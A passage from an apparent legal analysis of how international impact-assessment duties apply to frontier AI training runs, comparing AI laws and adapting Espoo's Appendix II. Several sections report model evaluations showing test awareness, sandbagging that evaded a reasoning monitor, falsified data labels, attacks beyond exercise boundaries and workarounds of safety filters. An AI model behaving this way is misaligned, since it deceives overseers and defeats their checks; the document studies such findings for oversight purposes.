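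Bhandari, the third judge to write about content, was less confident. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, he thought one could plausibly argue that international law sets no binding minimum. He wanted states to agree on one in a worldwide treaty, with the Espoo Convention as a starting point. As an example of minimum contents, he quoted the UNEP list, which is less demanding than Espoo's. It includes alternatives, ways to reduce the harm, gaps in the assessor's knowledge, whether the project is likely to affect another state, and a short summary for readers without technical training.

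Dugard's elements are the most defensible minimum under present law because they follow from the purpose of the duty. A study that ignored harm abroad could not help a state prevent it. Bhandari made clear that his longer list is a proposal, and a court would probably treat an omission from it as, at most, evidence of carelessness.

### China's missing assessment

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a dispute between the Philippines and China, the tribunal went further into the quality of an assessment. From the end of 2013, China built about 12.8 million square metres of artificial land on seven coral reefs. Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must assess such activities and communicate reports of the results.

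Chinese officials said repeatedly that they had made thorough environmental studies. China refused to take part in the case, so the tribunal and its experts looked for the studies themselves. They found only a statement and a report from China's State Oceanic Administration. The tribunal compared these with China's own 2002 law, which requires an assessment to be objective, open and comprehensive and to include suggestions for monitoring. Neither document met that standard, and both were "far less comprehensive" than assessments that other international courts had reviewed.

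Even so, the tribunal did not find that China had failed to make an assessment, since the government might have had a better one on file. It found a breach because China had not communicated one to anybody, even after the tribunal asked for a copy. An unpublished study could not satisfy the treaty, even if it showed that a government had been careful.

Mbengue (2016), in *The South China Sea Arbitration*, noticed that the tribunal treated comprehensiveness as the most important quality of an assessment without explaining what it meant. Valdez, a law scholar in Manila, more optimistically reads the award as setting minimum requirements for assessments. The award shows that judges will read an assessment critically and compare it with others, but an official drafting one could not learn from the award which chapters to include.

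Judging a state by its own law also disadvantages states with demanding laws on AI assessments, because foreign lawyers can hold them to those laws but have no comparable standard for states without one. Due diligence reduces this disadvantage, because a careful government would be expected to have some rules for a dangerous activity, but does not remove it.

The award is weaker authority for AI than for the sea. The duty to communicate came from the treaty, and customary law requires notification only in the circumstances the Court described in 2015. The tribunal could also check China's claims independently. For example, Chinese scientists said the builders had tried to avoid the spawning seasons of several fish, but satellite images showed work during those months. Satellite images cannot show whether a developer tested its model properly, so other governments would rely much more on the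 written assessment.

### The high seas agreement

States have since agreed on a minimum for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Their agreement on biodiversity in those areas, usually called the high seas agreement, dates from June 2023 and entered into force on 17 January 2026. It had 89 parties by May 2026, according to LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement*, and they expect to hold their first conference around January 2027.

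Article 33 of the agreement requires the state's assessment report to describe the activity, the present condition of the environment, the potential impacts (including cumulative impacts and those in waters that belong to states) and the measures to prevent or reduce them. The report must also cover uncertainties and gaps in knowledge, reasonable alternatives, the public consultation and the plans for follow-up, and include a non-technical summary. At sea, these states must now consider alternatives and consult the public, the two requirements that Argentina failed to obtain in Pulp Mills.

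IUCN's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026), a guide from an international conservation union whose members include governments, explains that the agreement also requires a state to publish its draft and final reports, as well as any decision that no assessment is needed. Other parties can register their views on such a decision, and a scientific body can make recommendations. The state in charge of the activity still decides whether to go ahead.

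For a project inside its own territory or waters that could seriously harm the high seas, a state may use its national procedure instead. It must then publish the reports and monitor the activity, and the scientific body may comment on the assessment. This would be a workable model for AI because governments already have different laws and are unlikely to replace them with a single procedure.

None of this binds a state in its regulation of AI. The agreement protects the marine environment, and parties accepted its list as a treaty commitment, which is weak evidence that they thought custom already required it. Later conferences still have to set the detailed standards and guidelines. But the agreement shows that many states can agree on the headings of an assessment without agreeing on every method, and a future court might look to it when deciding what a careful state would include.

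### What the AI laws require

Lawmakers wrote the existing AI laws for domestic purposes, and few of the rules mention other countries. The main ones compare as follows:

| Rules | Risks covered | Harm abroad | Who checks | Access for other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Systemic risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Outside the Act's main focus | The European Commission's AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |
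| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Not excluded | The state's attorney general; no compulsory audit | Published documents only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Not excluded | A new state office | Published documents only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | Similar to California |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Mainly harmful content and misuse of data | No | The Cyberspace Administration | No provision |
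| White House accord of September 2026 | Standards still to come | Not yet specified | Outside auditors hired by the companies | Not yet specified |

The European rules require the most. The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks "at Union level". The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show compliance, names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test it.

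An assessment of these risks in Europe would also reveal much about the danger elsewhere, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous everywhere. But some countries are more exposed than others, and a model that could not break into a well-defended European hospital system may easily break into one that runs old software. Donoghue saw a similar problem in the road case, where Costa Rica could not sample the river without Nicaragua's permission. A European assessment that left out foreign hospitals could satisfy the Act and still miss the harm that matters under customary law.

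California's law has the opposite strengths. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition does not say where the victims must be, so a company could hardly leave out foreign deaths. But the threshold is far too high for international purposes. A run that risked $100 million of damage to hospitals abroad would probably pose a risk of significant harm under the ILC Prevention Articles, but a company could ignore that risk under California's definition.

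The law also lets the company decide much of the assessment's content. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, responds to them and uses outside evaluators, but it chooses its own thresholds. New York's law takes the same approach. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which no other American state had done before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

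China's 2023 measures require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard lists 31 risks for them to check, mostly about content, such as material that threatens the political system, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not require an assessment of a training run for a model meant only for export.

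The White House accord is the hardest to judge. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. The standards may prove demanding, but the commitments are voluntary. A government that relied on them would have to explain what it would do if a company stopped cooperating.

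Foreign governments have few ways to see any of these assessments. Their best chance is in the EU, where the Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. In California, anyone can read a developer's published reports, but the company may remove trade secrets and details that affect security. The more sensitive summaries about internal use go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for sending them abroad.

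### Could a company's framework be enough?

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A framework typically describes the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A government might argue that a company's framework and test results together are all the assessment that international law requires.

A framework describes how a company will judge its models in general, so it is not an assessment on its own. Because the customary duty concerns the risk of a particular activity, the company would have to apply the framework to the planned run and record the result before the run began. The company would also have to consider harm in other countries, which a framework designed around its domestic legal obligations may not cover.

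Even a good company assessment would not discharge the state's duty, because an official body still has to check it. Companies have a commercial interest in a favourable result and can change their frameworks. California requires a developer to publish any important change and the reasons for it, but does not require the state's approval.

A government could answer that paragraph 205 lets it choose its own procedure, which is a good argument for having the company write the assessment. Dugard would leave the choice of responsible authority to domestic law, and companies drew up the assessments in Pulp Mills. But Uruguay's environmental agency also reviewed the Botnia study, wrote its own report and attached conditions to the mill's permit. A government that did the same with a developer's assessment of a training run would have a reasonable case that it had met the duty, but not if all it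 did was learn that the company had a framework on its website.

### How different can two lawful assessments be?

Suppose two countries host developers planning similar training runs. The first requires an assessment of several hundred pages, tests by outside specialists, a comparison with a smaller or more restricted model, and a period for public comment. The second accepts a much shorter report from the developer, which a small team of officials checks in private. The second country does not require the developer to consider alternatives, and it consults nobody outside the government.

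Both assessments could be lawful under paragraph 205, provided the second came before the run, examined the serious risks to other countries and rested on evidence a court could later inspect. The first country could not then complain merely because its own procedure was better. Governments have good reasons to want this flexibility, since methods of testing AI models change quickly and a fixed list of tests could soon be out of date.

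Leaving the content of assessments to each state's own law disadvantages the countries that a training run might harm. They could receive two reports that use different tests and different definitions of an unacceptable risk, and be unable to tell which run was more dangerous. A developer might also prefer to train where the assessment is easiest.

Due diligence should narrow the gap as the danger grows, because paragraph 205 ties the content of an assessment to the size of the project and its likely harm. The second country's short report might be enough for a modest extension of a well-understood model, but it would be very hard to defend if the previous model had shown dangerous abilities, even if domestic law required nothing more.

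## What would an assessment of a frontier training run contain?

The best-known list of contents for an impact assessment is Appendix II of the Espoo Convention, which names nine elements, from a description of the activity to a non-technical summary. The list does not bind governments that regulate AI, and they have wide discretion over an assessment's content, but Bhandari suggested the convention as a starting point for a worldwide minimum. The list is also easy to adapt because it prescribes the minimum content only "in general terms", according to the UN commission under which states negotiated the convention (UNECE 2000).

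Developers already publish much of the information an assessment would need. A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, usually published at release. A risk report sets out the company's case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Three documents give a good idea of current practice: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). All three concern models that already existed, so they came too late to count as assessments of the training, but they show what developers can measure.

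| Element in Appendix II | Counterpart for a training run | How well developers can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and its purpose | Compute, data, methods, security and intended uses | Well, though they keep much of it secret |
| Alternatives, including no action | A smaller, later or differently trained model, or no new model | Roughly |
| Environment likely to be affected | People and computer systems abroad, and the models already in use | Poorly |
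| Effects and their significance | The harm that the run adds in other states | Poorly, although they can measure abilities |
| Mitigation | Filtered data, safeguards, security and limits on access | Fairly well |
| Predictive methods, assumptions and data | Scaling trends, results from earlier models, simulations | Well for averages, poorly for particular abilities |
| Gaps in knowledge | Abilities and behaviour that tests may miss | Fairly well |
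| Monitoring and later analysis | Tests during training, monitoring of use, checks on the forecasts | Fairly well on their own servers |
| Non-technical summary | A few pages that a foreign ministry can understand | Easy, but current summaries are too technical |

### The run and its purpose

A developer knows nearly everything it needs for the first element, including the planned compute, the sources of data and the practice tasks. The difficulty is that developers keep much of this secret. OpenAI describes Astra's training in a few short paragraphs, which mention diverse data, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that its data included text generated by other models. Neither description gives the amount of compute or the model size.

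Some of these details would help competitors or criminals. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic said it had removed passages that could increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, and that it would ask reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. An impact assessment could similarly have a full version for the government's own experts and a shorter one for other states.

An assessment should state the purpose of the training run because some models are never released to the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. An assessment of such a model would focus on the risk of theft and on what the model could do inside the company.

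### A world that already has capable models

Appendix II requires a description of the environment that the activity is likely to affect, often called the baseline. For Costa Rica's road, this would have meant describing the slopes, the soil and the sediment already in the river. For a training run, the assessor has to describe the exposure of people and computer systems abroad, and how much harm existing models make possible.

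Existing models matter because the assessment should count only the harm that the run adds:

added harm = expected harm with the new model − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals using existing models cause $200 million of damage a year to hospitals abroad, and would cause $230 million with the new model. The training run would add $30 million a year. An assessor who ignored existing models would attribute all $230 million to the run.

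The second term is hard to estimate because it concerns the future, and other companies will keep releasing models during the months a run takes. A developer could argue that a competitor will soon offer the same abilities, so its own run adds almost nothing. If every developer argued this, all their assessments would find no harm, so combined risk needs separate treatment. A partial solution is to calculate the added harm twice, once against the models people can already use and once against those the assessor expects by the release date. The assessor should have to give evidence for the second group, such as a competitor's announcement.

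The run can also change what competitors do. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", though the company was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that apply to work on frontier language models. If a new model helps other developers build theirs sooner, the assessment of its training run should include some of the harm from those later models.

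Current documents are weakest on how exposed other countries are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about Astra's safety and does not mention effects on other countries. Anthropic's executive summary does not mention them either, and no heading in its system card concerns them.

The companies' tests can still be relevant abroad. Anthropic, for example, tests its models' hacking abilities on the Firefox browser, which is used worldwide. But to estimate the harm to a particular country, an assessor would need to know which software its hospitals run, how quickly they update it and how long they could manage without it. A developer rarely has this information, though the country's own government might.

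### Comparing the alternatives

Appendix II asks for reasonable alternatives, such as a different location or technology, where this is appropriate, and also for the option of not going ahead. For a training run, the main alternatives are:

- a smaller model, which would probably have weaker dangerous abilities but also be less useful;
- a later run, which would give software makers time to fix flaws and researchers time to improve their tests;
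- a model trained differently, for example without hazardous biology in its data or hacking among its practice tasks;
- no run at all.

The system cards mostly compare a new model with its predecessors, which shows whether it is safer than they were but not whether the company could have built a safer one. They come closest to comparing alternatives when they discuss release. Anthropic offers the same weights in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

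A developer cannot afford to train every alternative at full size. It can instead train small models with and without a certain kind of data and compare them, although a difference between small models may not hold for large ones. The comparison has to come early, because a company that has reserved its chips for a large run will be reluctant to choose a smaller one.

Developers often argue against the option of no run by saying that if careful companies stop, careless ones will lead. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, notes that the report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier. The developers' argument belongs in an assessment, since a project's benefits are a reason to accept some risk. But the company making it has a financial interest in the answer, and without details the argument would justify any run, so the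 company should have to say which competitor would take the lead, how soon, and why that competitor's model would be more dangerous.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

An assessor can forecast a model's abilities from scaling trends or from tests of the previous model. Both methods work much better for some abilities than for others.

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, used scaling trends from models with less compute to predict the scores of models with ten times as much. On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score and 18 points for individual tasks.

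An assessment needs forecasts of particular dangerous abilities, where errors are likely to be closer to the higher of Owen's figures. OpenAI uses a score of 54 per cent as a warning level on one test of correcting laboratory protocols, because an expert at the 80th percentile scored that much. If a forecast for such a test were 45 per cent, with an error of 18 points either way, the model could score well below the warning level, at 27 per cent, or well above it, at 63 per cent. Owen's figures come from older models and ordinary tasks, so they are only a rough guide to the error in forecasts of dangerous abilities.

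Results from the previous model can be even more misleading. Suppose an official had assumed that Astra would perform exactly like GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The system card shows how well that forecast would have done:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble properly (correlation with laboratory results) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
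| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Following instructions about how to word its reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Attacking a planted decoy system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

The forecast would have been almost exactly right for the two biology tests and far too pessimistic for the decoy test. For maths without written reasoning, it would have been too low by a factor of more than eight. This ability matters for safety because developers monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning, and a model that needs less of it gives them less to read. The AI Security Institute, which ran the maths test, warned that the result might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

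Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". An assessment should therefore give a range for each important ability, and a wider one if the developer is changing its methods.

Once a model exists, developers can forecast its behaviour by simulating its use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. This method can inform a checkpoint before wide internal use, but not a decision on whether to allow pre-training.

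Even late forecasts can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

### From abilities to harm

Appendix II also calls for an estimate of how significant the effects would be. Developers usually assess only whether the model has crossed a threshold of ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". It placed Astra at High for biology and chemistry and at Critical for cybersecurity, making Astra the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many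 well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A government that read the cybersecurity finding would struggle to conclude that the model posed no risk abroad, but these thresholds do not measure harm. In a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored about 56 per cent, while an expert at roughly the 80th percentile scored 31 per cent. This is strong evidence that Astra could help someone in a laboratory, but it is not an estimate of how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed only because of the model, or how many people would die.

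For deliberate misuse, an assessor could connect the two with a simple formula:

added harm = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Police and intelligence agencies may be able to estimate the number of attempts, and economists or epidemiologists may be able to estimate the harm. It is hardest to estimate how much the model raises the chance of success. Researchers can study this by giving people a task with and without the model, but they cannot ethically run the full experiment for a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks.

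A company's choice of threats can also leave out significant harm. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Criminal hacking is not one of them, although Anthropic covers its models' hacking abilities in its system cards. An assessment for other states would have to include criminal hacking, since attacks on foreign computer systems are among the more likely kinds of cross-border harm.

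### Safeguards that work only if someone checks them

Developers describe their precautions in detail. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, restricts access to them, monitors the model whenever it uses tools, and tests its alignment before allowing internal use. It also reports how well some precautions work. Attackers had an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27 per cent against its predecessor, in a test of 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads.

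An assessor also has to confirm that each safeguard is switched on. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who relied on a description of the filters then would have assumed they were working. An assessment should therefore record who checks each safeguard and how often.

The assessment should also estimate the harm that remains after safeguards are applied. Filters on a company's own servers do nothing if a thief copies the model's weights, so the estimate has to cover theft separately.

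### What tests can miss

Developers are fairly open about what they do not know. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompts or further training might reveal more. Anthropic says its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

Models often notice when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

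Another problem is "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI admitted that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag when told to, but that ability alone makes a low score less reassuring. Since assessors use one model's scores to forecast the next model's, undetected sandbagging would also distort the following assessment.

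Models can also falsify their work. In a simulated research task on AI welfare described by OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 other runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections.

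These results matter for any assessment that a developer writes with a model's help. A model might help to design the tests, run them or summarise the results, and a false result at any stage could look like an honest mistake. Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in its August report and its September system card. Such a review can be useful, because a model may notice errors that tired staff miss, but it should not replace a human reviewer.

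The evidence is limited because Astra falsified labels in only 0.17 per cent of the runs, and it may behave differently on routine work for an impact assessment than in a simulated research task. A developer should therefore check the model's work directly, for example by hiding problems with known answers among the model's tasks, having people redo a random sample, and giving the same work to another company's model.

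### Monitoring and a summary for outsiders

Developers can closely monitor models running on their own servers. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions. Effects abroad are harder to monitor. A hospital in another country may not know that an attacker used AI, let alone which model, so the assessment should give foreign authorities a contact at the developer and a way to share evidence.

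Appendix II also mentions analysis after the project, which for a training run should include comparing the forecasts with the results. If a developer's forecasts were wrong by 20 points, officials would know to allow a wider margin next time. Over several runs, these comparisons would produce the record of forecasting accuracy that is missing for dangerous abilities.

The summary is the easiest element to improve. OpenAI covers its main findings about Astra in seven points, but uses the term "Pareto improvement" without defining it. Anthropic describes updates to its risk assessments as changes from earlier documents, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it did so again for its November models. An official abroad may therefore need to read two or three long documents to learn the current assessment. A summary for other states should stand on its own and start with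 the harm that could reach them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer in one country plans to train a model called Heron 2. The table summarizes an assessment made before pre-training. All the details and numbers are invented except the 18-point error, which comes from Owen.

| Element | Assessment of Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations (500 billion weights, 100 trillion tokens), ten times the compute of Heron 1. The developer will use the model internally and later sell access, but will not publish the weights. |
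| Alternatives | No run; a third of the compute; the same run six months later; the same run without hacking among the practice tasks. |
| Environment likely to be affected | Hospitals in 40 countries with outdated software. Criminals make about 200 serious attempts a year to break into them. With existing models, 10% succeed. |
| Effects and significance | The success rate rises to about 13% (range 10.5% to 20%). At $10 million per success, the added harm is about $60 million a year (range $10 million to $200 million). This is significant. |
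| Mitigation | Removing the hacking tasks and checking the identity of customers who want security help would limit the success rate to about 11%, for an added harm of $20 million a year. |
| Prediction | Heron 1 solved 30% of a set of hacking tests. The trend suggests 50% for Heron 2, with an error of about 18 points either way. |
| Gaps in knowledge | No study shows how a higher test score changes criminals' success. Heron 2 may recognise the tests. Six countries supplied no data on their hospitals. |
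| Monitoring | Repeat the tests at every checkpoint and stop the run if the score passes 60%. Compare the forecasts with the results three months after release. |
| Non-technical summary | Heron 2 would probably help criminals attack more foreign hospitals successfully. A change to its training and stricter checks on customers could prevent about two-thirds of the added harm. |

The misuse formula gives the main estimate of harm: 200 attempts × 3 percentage points × $10 million = $60 million. The 3-point rise is the weakest number in the table because it depends on a judgement about how test scores relate to real crime. If the true rise were 10 points, the added harm would be $200 million.

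The baseline matters almost as much. If a competitor were certain to release an equally capable model six months after Heron 2, the added harm in the first year would fall from $60 million to about $30 million. The assessment should report both figures.

An official who doubted all the dollar amounts could still learn from the comparison of alternatives. Removing the hacking tasks would probably reduce the harm whether the original estimate was too high or too low, and the developer can make that change only before post-training. A real assessment would need similar calculations for biological weapons, theft of the weights and loss of control, where the estimates would be even less certain.

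### Self-assessment or independent audit?

Companies do most of this work themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. In-house testing lets the developer read the model's full reasoning and test the model at every stage without sending secrets outside the company.

But outsiders can find things that developers miss. In OpenAI's own test with a decoy system, Astra made no attacks. The AI Security Institute then put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the institute's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so the real rate could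 be lower.

Outside reviewers can also challenge a company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this conclusion. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion, even though the company had given METR non-public material.

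Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, call for compulsory independent audits that cover the whole of development and protect trade secrets. They draw on aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout and regulators can inspect it. They also cite research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which found that the Japanese nuclear industry had formal safety procedures but tended to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. AI assessments run the same risk, because a company can fill in all nine elements of Appendix II without looking hard at any of them. The aviation analogy is weaker, since engineers can specify what aircraft software should do, while a model may gain abilities that nobody planned.

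The auditor's access limits the quality of an audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of Astra's monitorability.

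Audits can also miss problems and create new ones. In its tests, the institute found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research, but Apollo caught the model falsifying data in a different research task. Some of the break-ins of 2026 happened in outside testers' environments, so a government should hold auditors to the same security rules as developers.

The most workable arrangement is for the developer to write the assessment and an independent auditor to check it. The auditor should choose which tests to repeat, see the training records and be free to publish a conclusion the company dislikes. A public body should appoint the auditor, or at least approve the choice, because a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor's instructions should explicitly cover harm in other countries. Otherwise, an auditor might check only whether the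 company followed its own framework, and approve an assessment that omits harm to foreign hospitals.

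## Which states count as potentially affected when the risk is global?

In the river cases, the judges never had to work out which state was at risk, because it was clear from the geography. The Botnia mill stood on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina and discharged into the water. Costa Rica's road ran beside a river that belonged to Nicaragua. In both cases, an expert could trace the possible harm by following the current.

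Under the definitions in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a potentially affected state is any state that faces a risk of significant harm in its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control, such as a ship on the high seas. It does not have to border the state of origin, and several states may qualify at once. Harm can be traced even over long distances. In 1986, wind carried radioactive material from Chernobyl across much of Europe, and monitors at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

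But the drafters required a physical link between the activity and the harm, and they expected most activities to concern only a few states. Neither the requirement nor the expectation fits a frontier model well.

### Where harm from a model could go

A criminal in one country could use a model trained in another to attack a hospital in a third. The location of the data centre would not help predict the location of the hospital, because the criminal would probably choose a target with weak computer security and enough money to pay a ransom. If someone instead used the model to make a biological weapon, the outbreak would start in one place and spread through air travel.

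The states that a loss of control could affect are even harder to identify. A model more capable than those in the break-ins of 2026 might escape its developer's control and copy itself onto rented or stolen computers, which could be in almost any country.

Attacks on infrastructure can result from misuse or loss of control, and the damage tends to spread through shared software. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread through company networks and shut down computers at the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Even someone who knew the hackers' plan and target could not have listed every country that would be affected.

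An assessor can still learn something about exposure by finding out which countries' hospitals run a vulnerable program, or which power grids depend on the same control equipment. This evidence helps identify potentially affected states, much as a map shows which states a river runs through, but it goes out of date whenever a hospital updates its software.

### Could the answer be that no state is affected?

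A government might argue that a risk to everyone is a risk to no state in particular, so it has nobody to notify. Arithmetic gives this argument some force. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage in one country, and each of 100 countries is equally likely to be the victim:

total expected harm = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

expected harm per country = $100 million ÷ 100 = $1 million

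The total risk is probably high enough to require an assessment. But each country has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked, so the government could say that none of them faces a significant risk. It would then have to assess the run but would not have to tell anyone the result.

Which states count depends mostly on Article 2 of the Prevention Articles, under which a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm can count if the harm would be disastrous. A $10 billion loss would be a disaster for a country that produces $20 billion a year, but not for the United States. A small state could therefore count as potentially affected by a training run when a large one does not.

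If a state of origin cannot, despite its best efforts, identify every affected state before it authorises an activity, the International Law Commission still expects it to notify the others once it has had a reasonable time to identify them.

In the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice, some governments made a related argument that the duty to prevent harm covered only direct cross-border damage, and that climate change was different because it was cumulative and global. The Court answered in paragraph 134 of its opinion that the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" and applies to global environmental concerns. It would be strange if a state had to warn its neighbour about a danger from a factory but did not have to warn anyone about a danger to the whole world.

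The Court said that due diligence "sometimes" requires notification, and the argument is right that a government has less reason to send a warning that no recipient could use. But recipients could often act on a warning about the harms people most fear from AI, for example by updating hospital computers or improving surveillance for new diseases.

### States where the developer will offer the model

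The easiest list of potentially affected states to draw up would be the countries where the developer plans to sell access. The developer already has this list, and people in those countries will use the model most.

However, attackers can use a model to harm people who are not customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have long excluded China and Russia from the countries where they offer their models, but a criminal elsewhere could use those models against a Chinese hospital. People in the excluded countries would bear some of the risk and get few of the benefits.

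A list of planned markets also fails to identify the affected states when a company keeps a model to itself, as with Anthropic's Model 2, or when harm occurs during testing. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, the planned market no longer matters. A government that relied on sales plans could shorten its list of affected states by asking the company to sell in fewer places, without making anyone safer.

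Market access is better treated as one piece of evidence that a state is potentially affected. Heavy use of a model in a country's banks or ministries exposes that country in a particular way, because a fault in the model could disrupt all of them at once.

### States least able to defend themselves

Another possibility is to notify the countries that would suffer most from an attack or an outbreak. They most need time to prepare and are least likely to discover the danger themselves.

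Vulnerability does not give a state a separate legal status. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice recognised that small island states are likely to suffer more than others, but said the rules on state responsibility do not change with the category of the injured state. A weak health system or old software is therefore evidence that a country is potentially affected, and a well-defended country can still qualify on other grounds.

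A single ranking of countries by vulnerability would be misleading. A country whose hospitals keep paper records has little to fear from hackers but may be badly prepared for an epidemic. A rich country may have excellent security teams but far more connected equipment for an attacker to disable. The assessor would have to judge vulnerability separately for each kind of harm. The results would have to stay confidential, since a published list of the worst-defended hospital systems would help criminals choose targets.

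### The case for notifying every state

Two texts from 2025 support notifying every state of a global risk, although both concern the environment.

The International Court of Justice described climate change as a "quintessentially universal risk to all States". It held that states' duties to protect the climate system, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are *erga omnes*, meaning that states owe them to the international community as a whole. Brunnée argues that the holding also covers the procedural duties, because the Court referred to states' "obligations" in general when it described what they owe to all.

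This does not settle whom to notify about AI. The Court reasoned that all states share an interest in global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas, whereas a hospital or a power grid belongs to a particular country. An advocate could reply that the Court mentioned the climate system only as an example of a "global common good", and that it has long recognised duties outside environmental law that are owed to all states, such as the prohibition of genocide. An uncontrolled AI system or an engineered epidemic might threaten every state as seriously as climate change does. This argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted it for a dangerous technology.

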